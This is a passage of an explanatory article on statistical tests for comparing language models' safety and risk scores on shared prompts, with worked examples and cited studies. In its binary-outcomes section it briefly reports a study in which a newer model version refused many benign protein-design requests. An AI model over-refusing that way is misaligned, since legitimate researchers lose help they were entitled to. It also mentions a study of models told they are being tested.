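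In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, repeated-measures ANOVA had a false positive rate close to the intended 5% when its assumptions held. It gave a false positive in 5.2% of 2,000 simulated comparisons of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Every pair of models had the same correlation, so the simulation does not show what happens when sphericity fails.

### Several answers to each prompt

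When each model answers each prompt several times, F has two possible denominators, and the choice between them can matter more than all the assumptions above.

Suppose each score in the invented table is the average of ten answers, and answers from the same model to the same prompt have a variance of 2. An ANOVA of all 180 answers multiplies the earlier mean squares by ten, so the mean square for models becomes 60 and the residual becomes 8. The residual is now called the model-by-prompt interaction, and it measures how much the gaps between models change from one prompt to another. The ANOVA also adds a mean square of 2 for variation within cells, meaning among one model's answers to one prompt.

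| Claim | Denominator | F |
|---|---|---|
| The models differ on prompts of this kind | Interaction, 8 | F(2,10) = 7.5, p = 0.010 |
| The models differ on these six prompts | Within cells, 2 | F(2,162) = 30, p < 0.000001 |

For conclusions about new prompts, the denominator of F is the interaction between model and prompt, which includes both the randomness of the answers and the chance that new prompts suit some models better than others. The variation within cells is enough if the conclusions cover only the six listed prompts, because then only the answers vary. Averaging the ten answers in each cell and then running an ordinary repeated-measures test gives the same result as using the interaction, F = 7.5.

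One answer per cell is not enough to separate the two sources of variation, so the residual contains both. This suits a claim about new prompts but usually makes the test too cautious for a claim about the listed prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a related problem in studies of prompt wording. A researcher who collects one answer per prompt may mistake random variation between answers for an effect of the wording.

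Using the within-cell denominator for a claim about new prompts produces many false positives. Suppose the three models are equally risky over all prompts of this kind, and the variation is as in the example. The mean square for models would still be, on average, four times the mean square within cells, because some models do better than others on any given sample of prompts. The difference between models would be significant at the 0.05 level 47% of the time, or 91% of the time with 100 answers per prompt instead of ten.

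### Clark's argument about language

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in experiments where many people responded to a small set of words. Researchers tested whether their results would hold for new people but not for new words, yet still drew conclusions about language in general. They treated people as a random effect, meaning a sample from a wider population, and words as a fixed effect, meaning that the conclusions cover only the words tested. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. According to *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016), the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of people grows. In a comparison of language models, repeated answers correspond to the people and prompts to the words.

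Chang and Lane illustrate the point with two invented data sets in which people rate ice cream and cake in the same three flavours. Every person's average rating is the same in both data sets, so a test that treats only people as a sample gives F(1,4) = 64 and p = 0.001 each time. In one data set, ice cream rates 1.7 to 3.3 points higher than cake in every flavour. In the other, it rates 1.3 points lower in one flavour and 3.0 and 6.3 points higher in the other two. When the analysis also treats flavours as a sample, p is 0.019 for the consistent data and 0.18 for the inconsistent data. Similarly, a comparison of language models still needs to treat prompts as a sample when every model receives the same prompts.

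Clark proposed approximate F ratios that allowed for variation across both people and words. According to Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, researchers in the psychology of language instead came to accept a result if it was significant in two separate tests, one across people and one across words. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the false-positive rate of either test alone could, in extreme cases, be at least ten times the intended rate. In comparisons of language models, each answer belongs to one model and one prompt, so the model-by-prompt interaction is a suitable denominator for the F ratio and no approximation is needed.

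Other fields were slower to adopt Clark's advice. Chang and Lane checked two 2015 issues of a journal on learning and memory. Of the 34 articles that aimed to generalise to both new people and new materials, only 12 used a suitable analysis.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied Clark's argument to GSM-Symbolic, a test of language models' mathematical reasoning that contains 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics questions. An earlier study of 25 models had reported consistently lower accuracy on the variants than on the original questions. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, treating the 100 question templates as the sample, and found a significant change in accuracy for only eight. Treating the 5,000 variants as the sample could have given false confidence in these comparisons of two question sets within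 each model, and could do the same in comparisons between models.

### Mixed models and the same mistake

Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random effects. A researcher comparing language models on shared prompts would normally enter the language models as fixed effects and the prompts as random effects. If each language model answers each prompt once, this analysis usually gives the same F as repeated-measures ANOVA.

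With several answers per cell, the mixed model also needs a random effect for the model-by-prompt interaction. A random effect for prompts alone (a random intercept) allows some prompts to be more dangerous than others but assumes that the gaps between models are the same on every prompt. In the example with ten answers per cell, leaving out the interaction gives F = 25.5 instead of 7.5.

Barr and colleagues found in simulations that models with only random intercepts can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates. Lin gives sample code with only random intercepts, but advises adding effects that vary by item or session where the design requires them. Długosz and colleagues also used only a random intercept, but they calculated p-values by resampling whole templates, which allows the effect to differ between templates.

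Readers can often detect the mistake from the denominator degrees of freedom. For a claim about new prompts, with n independent prompts and k models, there should be at most (n − 1)(k − 1), which is 10 for the invented table. The faulty mixed model would have 172.

### A one-way test on shared personas

Degrees of freedom can also show that a study has ignored pairing. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, compared political replies that four small models wrote under eight assigned personas on 180 topics. Olejnik averaged the scores over topics to get one mean for each of the 32 combinations of model and persona. This avoided counting 180 related replies as separate evidence.

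Olejnik ran a one-way ANOVA on the means and described them as independent across models. But all four models used the same eight personas, so the design was paired. The reported degrees of freedom are 3 and 28, whereas a repeated-measures test would have 3 and 21.

Olejnik published the mean for each persona's replies to counter-arguments, which is enough to recalculate two of the tests with small rounding errors. Differences between personas account for about three-quarters of the variation in ideological adherence and about four-fifths in the rate of extreme content, though Olejnik measured that rate for only four personas.

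| Measure | One-way, as published | One-way, recalculated | With personas as blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological adherence | F(3,28) = 0.26 | 0.22 | F(3,21) = 0.70 |
| Rate of extreme content | F(3,12) = 0.43 | 0.44 | F(3,9) = 2.75 |

Blocking does not overturn the published result, because neither difference becomes significant. For extreme content, though, p falls from about 0.7 to about 0.10 before any correction for sphericity. With only four personas, that is weak evidence either for or against a difference between the models. Sixteen unrelated scores from four identical models would give an η² of 0.2 on average, which is higher than the published 0.097 for extreme content that Olejnik labels a medium effect.

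Personas may not be the best choice of rows. Olejnik designed the eight personas deliberately, so it is hard to say what wider population they represent. The 180 topics, however, came from a much larger collection of online discussions. Averaging each model's scores over the personas would leave one row per topic and give a test with 3 and 537 degrees of freedom. This would test whether the models differ on topics of this kind under these eight personas.

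### When the table has gaps

Standard repeated-measures ANOVA requires a score for every model on every prompt. If one model gives no reply to a prompt, the researcher has to drop that prompt for every model or fill in a value. A mixed-effects model can keep the prompt and use the other models' scores.

A mixed model handles prompts grouped into collections of very different sizes better than ANOVA does. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) chose one for this reason in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. They compared nine search systems on 30 data sets of 43 to 10,000 queries each, and included random effects for both the data set and the query.

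Missing replies can bias the results of a mixed model. The analysis relies on the assumption that, after allowing for the language model and the prompt, whether a reply is missing does not depend on the score it would have received. A safety filter that blocks the most dangerous replies breaks this assumption.

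## When are rank and permutation tests better?

Analysis of variance compares averages, so its result depends on the size of the gaps between scores. That is a weakness if the steps on a severity scale are unequal or one extreme score dominates a small study. Rank tests replace each score with its position from lowest to highest. Permutation tests can keep the original scores, and they obtain the p-value by shuffling the model names attached to them.

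Four rank tests cover most comparisons. As with ANOVA, the choice depends on whether the models answered the same prompts.

| Design | Two models | Three or more models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | Mann-Whitney | Kruskal-Wallis |
| Same prompts for every model | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Friedman |

The Mann-Whitney test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, so "a Wilcoxon test" in a paper can mean either the paired or the unpaired version.

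### Ranking the invented table in two ways

The Kruskal-Wallis test ranks all 18 scores together, and tied scores share the average of their positions. The average ranks are 7.4 for A, 9.7 for B and 11.4 for C. The test statistic is

H = (number of scores − 1) × (variation in ranks between models / total variation in ranks)

Here H is 17 × 48.25/478 = 1.72. Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.42.

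The Friedman test ranks the models separately on each prompt. On prompt 1, A scores lowest and gets rank 1, B gets 2 and C gets 3. Over the six prompts the ranks add up to 7 for A, 13 for B and 16 for C, and each sum would be about 12 if the models did not differ. For n prompts, k models and rank sums R,

χ² = 12/(nk(k + 1)) × the sum of (R − n(k + 1)/2)²

This gives 12/72 × (25 + 1 + 16) = 7.0 and p = 0.03. As with ANOVA, the same scores give opposite conclusions depending on whether the test uses the pairing.

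Kendall's W, the usual effect size for the Friedman test, is χ²/(n(k − 1)), or 7/12 = 0.58 here. It is 0 if the models have no consistent order across prompts and 1 if their order is the same on every prompt. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that W does not test any particular pair of models.

For small tables, the chi-squared distribution only approximates the distribution of Friedman's statistic. Demšar's rule of thumb is to use it with more than 10 rows and more than 5 columns. Demšar also considers the ordinary Friedman p-value too large and prefers Iman and Davenport's version, F = (n − 1)χ²/(n(k − 1) − χ²). For the invented table, F(2,10) is 7.0 and p is 0.013. But six prompts allow only 46,656 possible sets of rankings, and 1,350 of them give a χ² of at least 7, so the exact p-value is 0.029. The adjusted p-value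 is too small here, and a small study can use the exact value instead.

### Losing the pairing

When skewed or merely ordered scores make ANOVA look unsuitable, a study with shared prompts needs a rank-based replacement for repeated-measures ANOVA. A common mistake is to choose Kruskal-Wallis, which replaces one-way ANOVA. For models A and C in the invented table, the Mann-Whitney test, which ignores the shared prompts, gives a p-value of about 0.2, while the signed-rank test, which pairs the scores by prompt, gives 0.03.

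*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 replied to the same 227 patient queries. A judge model rated each reply from 1 (no disclaimer or referral) to 5 (an urgent referral), so higher ratings mean more caution. The paper used the Kruskal-Wallis test "given the ordinal nature" of the ratings and found H = 37.22 and p < 0.001. Because all four models answered the same queries, the ratings were paired, and the Friedman test would have suited them better.

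The overall conclusion would probably hold under a paired test. All four models gave more cautious replies to more urgent queries, and pairing would remove much of that shared variation. Some comparisons between two models are less secure. Reis and colleagues report corrected p-values of 0.53 for Grok 3 against GPT-4o and 0.94 for Grok 3 against DeepSeek-V3. The paper's rating counts imply about 0.07 for each, close enough to 0.05 that a paired test could make either difference significant.

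Ignoring the pairing can also hide a difference. *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* (2026) uses a Kruskal-Wallis test to compare the accuracy of five models with 33 answers each, and reports no significant difference (p = 0.12). If the models answered the same 33 questions, a paired test might have detected a difference.

An, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, compared four models' answers to the same 25 questions using a suitable sequence of tests, a Friedman test followed by signed-rank tests for pairs of models. For the clinical usefulness of English answers, χ² was 31.2 with 3 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a W of 0.42. For how easy the Chinese answers were to understand, χ² was 9.3, p was 0.03 and W was only 0.12. No pair of models differed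 significantly on that measure after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study showed only that some difference existed.

The Kruskal-Wallis test is appropriate when observations are not paired across groups. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine in 150 separate sessions for each of three assigned personas. The "poor" persona played 37.4 rounds on average and the "rich" one 1.1. Session lengths were strongly skewed and sessions were not matched across personas, so Dubedy's Kruskal-Wallis test suited the design. However, it compared three personas of one model, not three models.

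### What each null hypothesis says

| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney | Both models' scores have the same distribution |
| Kruskal-Wallis | All the models' scores have the same distribution |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The differences between the two models are symmetric around zero |
| Friedman | On any prompt, every order of the models is equally likely |

None of these hypotheses is simply that the medians are equal. In the disclaimer study, all four medians were 4, yet the result was highly significant. The models differed at the ends of the scale. Sonnet 4 gave an urgent referral 87 times and GPT-4o 23 times. Hart (2001) made the same point about the Mann-Whitney test in an article titled *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*.

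The Mann-Whitney and Kruskal-Wallis tests compare medians if the models' score distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift up or down. Risk scores often can't meet this condition. For example, if most of a model's responses score zero, the lowest possible value, a safer model can't have the same distribution shifted down by a point. The signed-rank test is a test of the median paired difference only if the differences are symmetrically distributed.

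The table's hypothesis for the Mann-Whitney test is also broader than what the test can detect. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that it tests whether a score from one group is equally likely to be above or below a score from the other. Grendár simulated two groups with the same average but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Across 10,000 simulations with 1,000 scores in each group, the estimated probability that a score from one group would be above a score from the other averaged 0.500. The test could therefore fail to distinguish a model that always gives mildly bad answers from one that alternates between harmless and disastrous ones.

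The ordinary p-value is unreliable when the two models' scores have unequal spreads, because its formula assumes identical distributions. In Grendár's example, the formula underestimates the variability of the test statistic enough to produce a false positive about one time in ten at the 0.05 level. A significant result in this case need not mean that either model tends to score higher.

Rank tests do not require normal scores, but they do require independent prompts. Copying each row of the invented table ten times raises H from 1.72 to 18.1 and lowers p from 0.42 to 0.0001. The Friedman χ² rises from 7 to 70, while W stays at 0.58. Averaging related scores before testing fixes this, as it does for ANOVA.

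### When most responses score zero

Many risk prompts produce the same harmless score from every model. Tied models share the average rank, and the Friedman statistic then needs a correction. *MemCo* (2026), a comparison of methods for AI agents, gives the standard one, which divides χ² by

C = 1 − [the sum of (t³ − t) over all groups of ties] / [n(k³ − k)]

where t is the number of models tied in a group. With few ties the correction is negligible; three tied pairs in *MemCo* gave a C of 0.993.

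The tie correction matters much more when most responses are harmless. Suppose a researcher adds 94 prompts to the invented table, and all three models score zero on every one. Without the correction, χ² falls from 7.0 to 0.42 and p rises to 0.81. With it, χ² stays at 7.0 and p at 0.03, because prompts where every model ties carry no information about their order. The evidence that the models differ is as strong as before, but W drops from 0.58 to 0.035 because the choice of model makes no difference on most prompts.

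Researchers comparing two models also have to decide how to handle ties. Suppose one model scores worse on 10 prompts and the two tie on the other 90. If the researcher drops the ties, the sign test (the coin-toss calculation used earlier) gives p = 0.002. Demšar argues that ties support the null hypothesis and recommends splitting them evenly between the models, which changes the count to 55 to 45 and raises p to 0.37.

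Dropping ties is better for detecting a difference in risk, since a tie gives no evidence about which model is worse. The researcher then also needs to report the number of ties, so that readers do not mistake a consistent difference on 10 prompts for one that is common across prompts.

### Demšar's case for ranks

Besides the problem of sphericity, Demšar preferred rank tests because scores on different data sets may not be comparable. A gain of two percentage points on an easy task may not mean the same as two points on a hard one, so averaging them makes little sense. The Friedman test compares algorithms only within each data set. The signed-rank test, which Demšar recommended for two algorithms, does compare differences across data sets, but it uses only the order of their sizes.

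Ranks also limit the influence of extreme scores. Suppose the severity scale had no upper limit and model C scored 100 on prompt 6 instead of 10. C would look even worse, but the p-value of the paired t-test between C and A would rise from 0.003 to 0.31, because the extreme score inflates the standard deviation. The signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.03. It cannot go lower with six prompts, which is why the t-test is more powerful when its assumptions hold.

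The Friedman test and ANOVA often agree in practice. Demšar cites Milton Friedman's own comparison of the two on 56 problems, in which they agreed on significance at the 0.05 level in 50.

The main objection to using ranks for risk is that they discard information about severity. Suppose one model scores 2 on all 100 prompts, while another scores 1 on 85 of them and 10 on the other 15. The second model has a higher average (2.35) and far worse failures. Yet it is significantly safer by the signed-rank test (p < 0.0001), because it scores slightly lower on most prompts. The test assumes that the differences are symmetric, which they are not here, but a reader who saw only the p-value would not know that.

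### Why the other models matter

After a significant Friedman test, Demšar's procedure compares pairs of models with the Nemenyi test. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

Critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6n))

The value of q depends on the number of models and corrects for comparing every pair. For three models at the 0.05 level, q is 2.343, so the critical difference for the invented table is 1.35. A and C, with average ranks of 1.17 and 2.67, differ significantly, and the other two pairs do not.

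The Nemenyi test can require very large differences in rank when there are few rows. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compared seven methods on six data sets. For a difference between two methods to be significant, their average ranks had to differ by about 3.7 out of a possible 6.

A more serious problem is that a model's average rank depends on which other models are in the study. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that the result of comparing two algorithms can change even when neither algorithm's scores do. A small example, based on a case they describe, shows how large this effect can be.

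Suppose models P and Q answer 24 prompts. P is safer on 12 and Q on the other 12, so there is no evidence that either is safer overall. The researcher then adds two copies of one model that always score slightly worse on safety than the original.

| Models added | Order on 12 prompts, safest first | Order on the other 12 | Average rank of P | Average rank of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P, Q | Q, P | 1.5 | 1.5 |
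| Two copies of P | P, P1, P2, Q | Q, P, P1, P2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Two copies of Q | P, Q, Q1, Q2 | Q, Q1, Q2, P | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With four models and 24 prompts, the critical difference is 0.96. Adding copies of either P or Q therefore makes that model rank significantly safer than the other. The copies fall between P and Q only on prompts where the copied model is safer, so they widen the rank gap only on those prompts. The example is plausible because risk studies often include several versions of one model.

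Including other models in the comparison can also hide a real difference between two models. Benavoli and colleagues simulated results on 20 data sets for two algorithms that truly differed. A sign test detected the difference 94% of the time. With three much better algorithms added to the comparison, the average-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time, because its formula greatly overestimated how much the two algorithms' ranks varied.

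They also compared seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. The difference between two of the classifiers was significant in only seven of the ten possible groups of four that included both. The signed-rank test gave p = 0.0002 for that pair regardless of the group.

To address this, they recommend comparing each pair of models with a test that uses only those two models' scores, such as the signed-rank test, or the sign test if the differences are not symmetric. The p-values are then corrected for the number of comparisons. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms, followed its Friedman test of eleven models with signed-rank tests in this way.

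This makes each pair's uncorrected p-value independent of the other models, but the corrected result can still depend on them. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) showed that adding a weakened version of an algorithm can change which pairs are significant after Holm's correction, which depends on the other pairs' p-values. They recommend putting more weight on the pairwise differences and ordering the models by a measure that does not change when others are added. Average risk score is one such measure. Reporting uncorrected p-values beside the corrected ones would let readers see whether a pair's significance depends on which other models are included.

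### Shuffling the labels within each prompt

A permutation test can compare average scores, which keeps information about severity, without assuming a normal distribution. If two models behave alike, their scores for each prompt should be interchangeable. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a comparison of models that classify social-media comments, describes the procedure for 900 items. For each item, a coin toss decides whether to swap the two models' outputs. After each full round of tosses, the researcher recalculates the difference between the models. The p-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the observed difference.

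Swapping two models' scores on a prompt reverses the sign of their difference, so six prompts give 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, few enough to list. The differences between B and A add up to 6, and 10 patterns give a total of at least 6 in either direction, so p is 10/64 = 0.16. For C and A, only 2 patterns give a total at least as large as the real one in either direction, so p is 2/64 = 0.03. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, lists every pattern for up to 12 items and uses a random sample of patterns for larger sets.

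For three models, the researcher shuffles all three scores within each row. The invented table has 46,656 possible arrangements. The observed between-model sum of squares is 12, and 1,116 arrangements produce a value at least that large, so p is 0.024. Repeated-measures ANOVA gave 0.010, or 0.028 after the Greenhouse-Geisser correction. The exact Friedman test is the same procedure applied to ranks.

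Shuffling scores across different prompts would lose the pairing, as Kruskal-Wallis does.

The procedure assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the models' names within a prompt does not change the probability of any result. This is a stronger condition than equal average risk, because a steady model and an erratic one can have the same average without being exchangeable. With two such models and hundreds of independent prompts, the test of the average difference still works well. With three or more models, the false positive rate can rise if some pairs are more alike than others, much as it does in ANOVA when sphericity fails. For example, if two of three models are near-copies that always rank next to each other, the Friedman test's false positive rate rises from 5% to about 6%.

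### What to shuffle when scores are related

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) state in *Multi-level block permutation* that, as a general rule, permutation tests on dependent data should use only rearrangements that preserve the dependence. If each model answers each prompt ten times, a test that supports claims about new prompts must keep a model's ten answers to a prompt together when swapping model labels. Shuffling individual answers between models within a prompt tests only whether the models differ on the prompts used.

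When prompts share a template or scenario, a permutation test has to swap the model labels for the whole cluster at once. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure software, groups its tasks into 14 families of related scenarios. The test flips the signs of all the differences in a family together, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns. In the comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 patterns gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p was 0.0015. The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable for whole families, but not that tasks within a family have any particular degree of similarity.

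In the invented table with ten copies of each row, comparing B and A by tossing a coin for each of the 60 rows gives a p-value below one in a million, but tossing one coin for each set of ten copies gives 0.16, as in the original table.

The number of clusters limits how small the p-value can be. With ten templates, the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five it is 2/32, or about 0.06, so even a difference that appears in every prompt of every template cannot be significant at the 0.05 level.

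## How should yes-or-no and graded responses be analysed?

Many risk studies record only whether each response was harmful, so every score is 0 or 1. If two models answer the same prompts once each, the test of whether they differ depends only on the number of prompts on which they disagree.

### Two models on the same prompts

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 prompts, and a judge marks every response as harmful or harmless.

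| | B harmful | B harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A harmful** | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| **A harmless** | 15 | 68 | 83 |
| **Total** | 27 | 73 | 100 |

B's failure rate is 10 percentage points higher than A's. The 80 prompts on which the models agree add nothing to that gap, which comes entirely from the other 20. If neither model is riskier, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, from 1947, compares the number of prompts on which only B was harmful (b) with the number on which only A was (c):

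χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is 10²/20 = 5.0, and the chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom gives p = 0.025. The exact version uses the earlier coin-toss calculation and gives p = 0.041, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 in 20 tosses. The exact value is safer when there are few disagreements. Treating the columns as two separate sets of prompts would give p = 0.09.

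An exact two-sided p-value can fall below 0.05 only if there are at least six disagreements. Six in the same direction give a p-value of 0.031, as for C and A in the invented table, and five give 0.06. The total number of prompts affects the size of the gap but not this p-value. Six disagreements in the same direction produce a gap of 60 percentage points with 10 prompts and 0.6 points with 1,000.

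*When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends leaving out prompts on which two models are unlikely to disagree, since they cost money and add no power. The remaining prompts can show which model is worse, but failure rates measured on them no longer describe the original set. The paper uses a one-sided test because it checks only whether compression made a model worse. A drop of 0.79 points in accuracy gave p = 0.00002. A one-sided test halves the p-value in the example above to 0.021, so researchers need to choose it before they see which model did worse.

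### Several models on the same prompts

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to k models. If G is the number of harmful responses from each model and L is the number of models that responded harmfully to each prompt,

Q = (k − 1) × [k × ΣG² − (ΣG)²] / [k × ΣL − ΣL²]

The p-value for Cochran's Q comes from a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of models. Q equals McNemar's χ² when there are two models and the Friedman statistic with the correction for ties when there are more. Prompts on which every model gets the same score do not affect Q.

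Applying Q to the invented severity table shows how reducing graded scores to yes or no discards information. If a score of 5 or more counts as harmful, the models have 3, 3 and 4 harmful responses and disagree only on prompt 3. Q is 2.0 and p is 0.37, whereas the Friedman test on the full scores gave a p of 0.03. C's response is more severe than A's on every prompt, but both are usually on the same side of the cut-off.

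*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used Cochran's Q to compare three successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 protein-design requests. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Each version answered each request five times. Matching the versions answer by answer gave 703 rows and Q = 212.

Those rows include up to five answers to the same prompt, so they overstate the evidence for a claim about new prompts. Weidener and colleagues also took the majority result for each prompt. By that measure, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the same result on every prompt, while Opus 4.7 refused all the prompts they refused and 23 more. Those counts give Q = 46, which is still very strong evidence of a difference. But 21 of the 23 new refusals were on the benign version of a request, so the change mainly made the model less useful to legitimate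 researchers.

A majority vote treats three refusals out of five the same as five out of five. A researcher can preserve the difference by using the share of harmful answers in each cell as the score and comparing the shares with a paired or permutation test.

### Odds ratios and percentage points

Regressions for yes-or-no scores usually report odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In the table above, the odds of a harmful response are 17/83 = 0.20 for A and 27/73 = 0.37 for B, so the odds ratio is 1.8, while B's rate of harmful responses is 1.6 times A's. The two ratios are close when harmful responses are rare and move further apart as they become more common.

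For example, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, with five different opening notes. Some notes told the model that it was being tested. The figures below compare Gemma-3-27B's refusal rates in English and Kannada, averaged over the notes.

| Prompts | Refused in English | Refused in Kannada | Difference | Odds ratio |
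|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.5% | 22.2% | 20.7 points | 19.2 |
| Harmful | 79.9% | 95.4% | 15.5 points | 5.3 |

Gemma refuses harmful requests only 1.2 times as often in Kannada as in English, but the odds ratio is 5.3, which readers could mistake for a fivefold difference in refusal rates. The odds ratio of 19.2 for harmless prompts is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 47.9, because Gemma refused so few of them in English. Readers need the two rates or their difference beside any odds ratio.

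### The logistic mixed model

McNemar's test and Cochran's Q cannot adjust for other factors, such as language, or handle several answers per cell. A logistic mixed model can do both. It predicts the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, instead of the probability, which must stay between 0 and 1:

log(odds of a harmful response) = β(model) + u(prompt) + w(model, prompt)

Each language model has its own fixed effect, β. The prompt effect u is random, drawn from a normal distribution, and is higher for prompts that provoke harmful responses from every model. The random effect w allows a prompt's effect to differ between models. The difference between two models' β values is the logarithm of their odds ratio.

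*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for continuous scores. Models are fixed effects because researchers usually choose them deliberately and do not want to generalise to others.

As with severity scores, the regression needs the term w when each model answers each prompt more than once, unless the researcher first averages each model's answers to each prompt. If each model in the table repeated its answers ten times and every repeat were counted separately, McNemar's χ² would rise from 5 to 50. Including only a prompt effect in the regression does not prevent this kind of inflation.

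In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's programming interface. They asked 401 questions from tests of bias and safety three times under each of four conditions. The only random effect in their analysis was for the question, so it left out the equivalent of w. In each condition, all three runs gave the same answer to at least 79% of the questions, so the second and third runs added little new information. The p-values for accuracy are therefore probably too small for a claim about new questions.

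When each cell has a single yes-or-no answer, researchers usually leave w out of the regression. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) fits such a regression to results from 14 models, but only to describe the models and the difficulty of the problems. It uses Cochran's Q and exact McNemar tests to compare the models.

### Average rates

Fitting a mixed model with only a prompt effect to the two-by-two table gives an odds ratio of 15/5 = 3.0, not 1.8. Both figures are correct. For any one prompt, switching from model A to model B triples the odds of harm. The 1.8 is calculated from the average failure rates across all prompts, which are 17% for A and 27% for B. The ratio for a single prompt is larger because switching models makes little difference to the rate on prompts that are almost always safe or almost always harmful.

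Generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate the averages directly. The researcher fits a logistic regression without random effects and calculates the standard errors from the variation between clusters, here the prompts. The method allows any pattern of similarity among responses to the same prompt, so it needs no model-by-prompt term. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) uses GEE for this reason to analyse three models' answers to the same 376,350 Reddit questions, though it studies the style of the answers rather than their harmfulness.

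Garg and colleagues' main GEE analysis groups 23,874 responses to harmful prompts into 199 clusters, one for each original prompt and its translations. Overall, Qwen3-32B's odds of refusing are 0.64 times Gemma's. But Qwen3 refuses more often in English (85% against 80%, odds ratio 1.47) and much less often in Telugu (77% against 93%, odds ratio 0.23). The overall regression has no term for this interaction between model and language, so its single odds ratio averages these opposite results.

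GEE is better for estimating how often a language model fails across all requests of a kind, while a mixed model is better for estimating how switching language models changes the risk for a given request. The mixed model also shows how much prompts differ. Ordinary GEE handles missing replies less well because it assumes that whether a reply is missing is unrelated to any of the scores.

A mixed model can also produce average rates, but only if the researcher averages its predictions over the random effects. In the example, setting those effects to zero would give failure rates of about 4% and 12%. These are the rates for a prompt of middling danger, while the average rates are 17% and 27%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of whether AI helps beginners with biology tasks, averages over simulated random effects to avoid this error.

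### Graded severity

A cumulative-link model extends logistic regression to ordered grades. It treats the scale as a series of yes-or-no questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, these are whether the response scored at least 1 and whether it scored 2:

log(odds of scoring at least j) = β(model) + u(prompt) − θ(j)

The regression estimates each threshold θ from the data, so the steps between grades need not be equal. It has only one β for each language model, so the odds ratio between two language models is the same at every threshold, which is called the proportional-odds assumption.

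Suppose 20% of model P's responses score at least 1 and 5% score 2, while model Q's figures are 30% and 15%. The odds ratio is 1.7 for any harm but 3.4 for severe harm. A single ratio would fall between the two and understate how much more often Q's responses are severely harmful. To check the assumption, a researcher can fit a separate logistic regression at each threshold. If the odds ratios differ by enough to matter, it is better to report them separately or use a version of the model that lets β change between thresholds.

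*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of regression to analyse chatbots' replies to simulated users in distress. A language model played 30 invented people in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Each person appeared in two versions, one with delusional beliefs and one with distress alone. A judge model graded every reply from 0 to 2 for confirming a delusion and for enabling harm, and recorded whether the reply directed the user to help. The grades were analysed with cumulative-link models and the yes-or-no score with a logistic mixed model, with random effects for the person and the conversation.

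When the user was delusional, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion at all, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller models. Each of those four models had a coefficient more than 4.3 above Claude's, which corresponds to an odds ratio above 70. GPT-5.5 and Claude did not differ significantly (p = 0.65).

The yes-or-no results show why interactions matter. At mild distress, delusional beliefs multiplied the odds of a chatbot directing the user to help by 1.62. Once the user mentioned self-harm or harming others, that effect was multiplied by 0.39, so delusional beliefs lowered the odds to 0.63 times what they would otherwise be. These figures average over all the chatbots, and Aquilina and colleagues report that three offered help more often to delusional users and three less often. After the user mentioned harm, OLMo-3-7B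 offered help in 37.2% of replies to users without delusional beliefs and 8.3% of replies to users with them.

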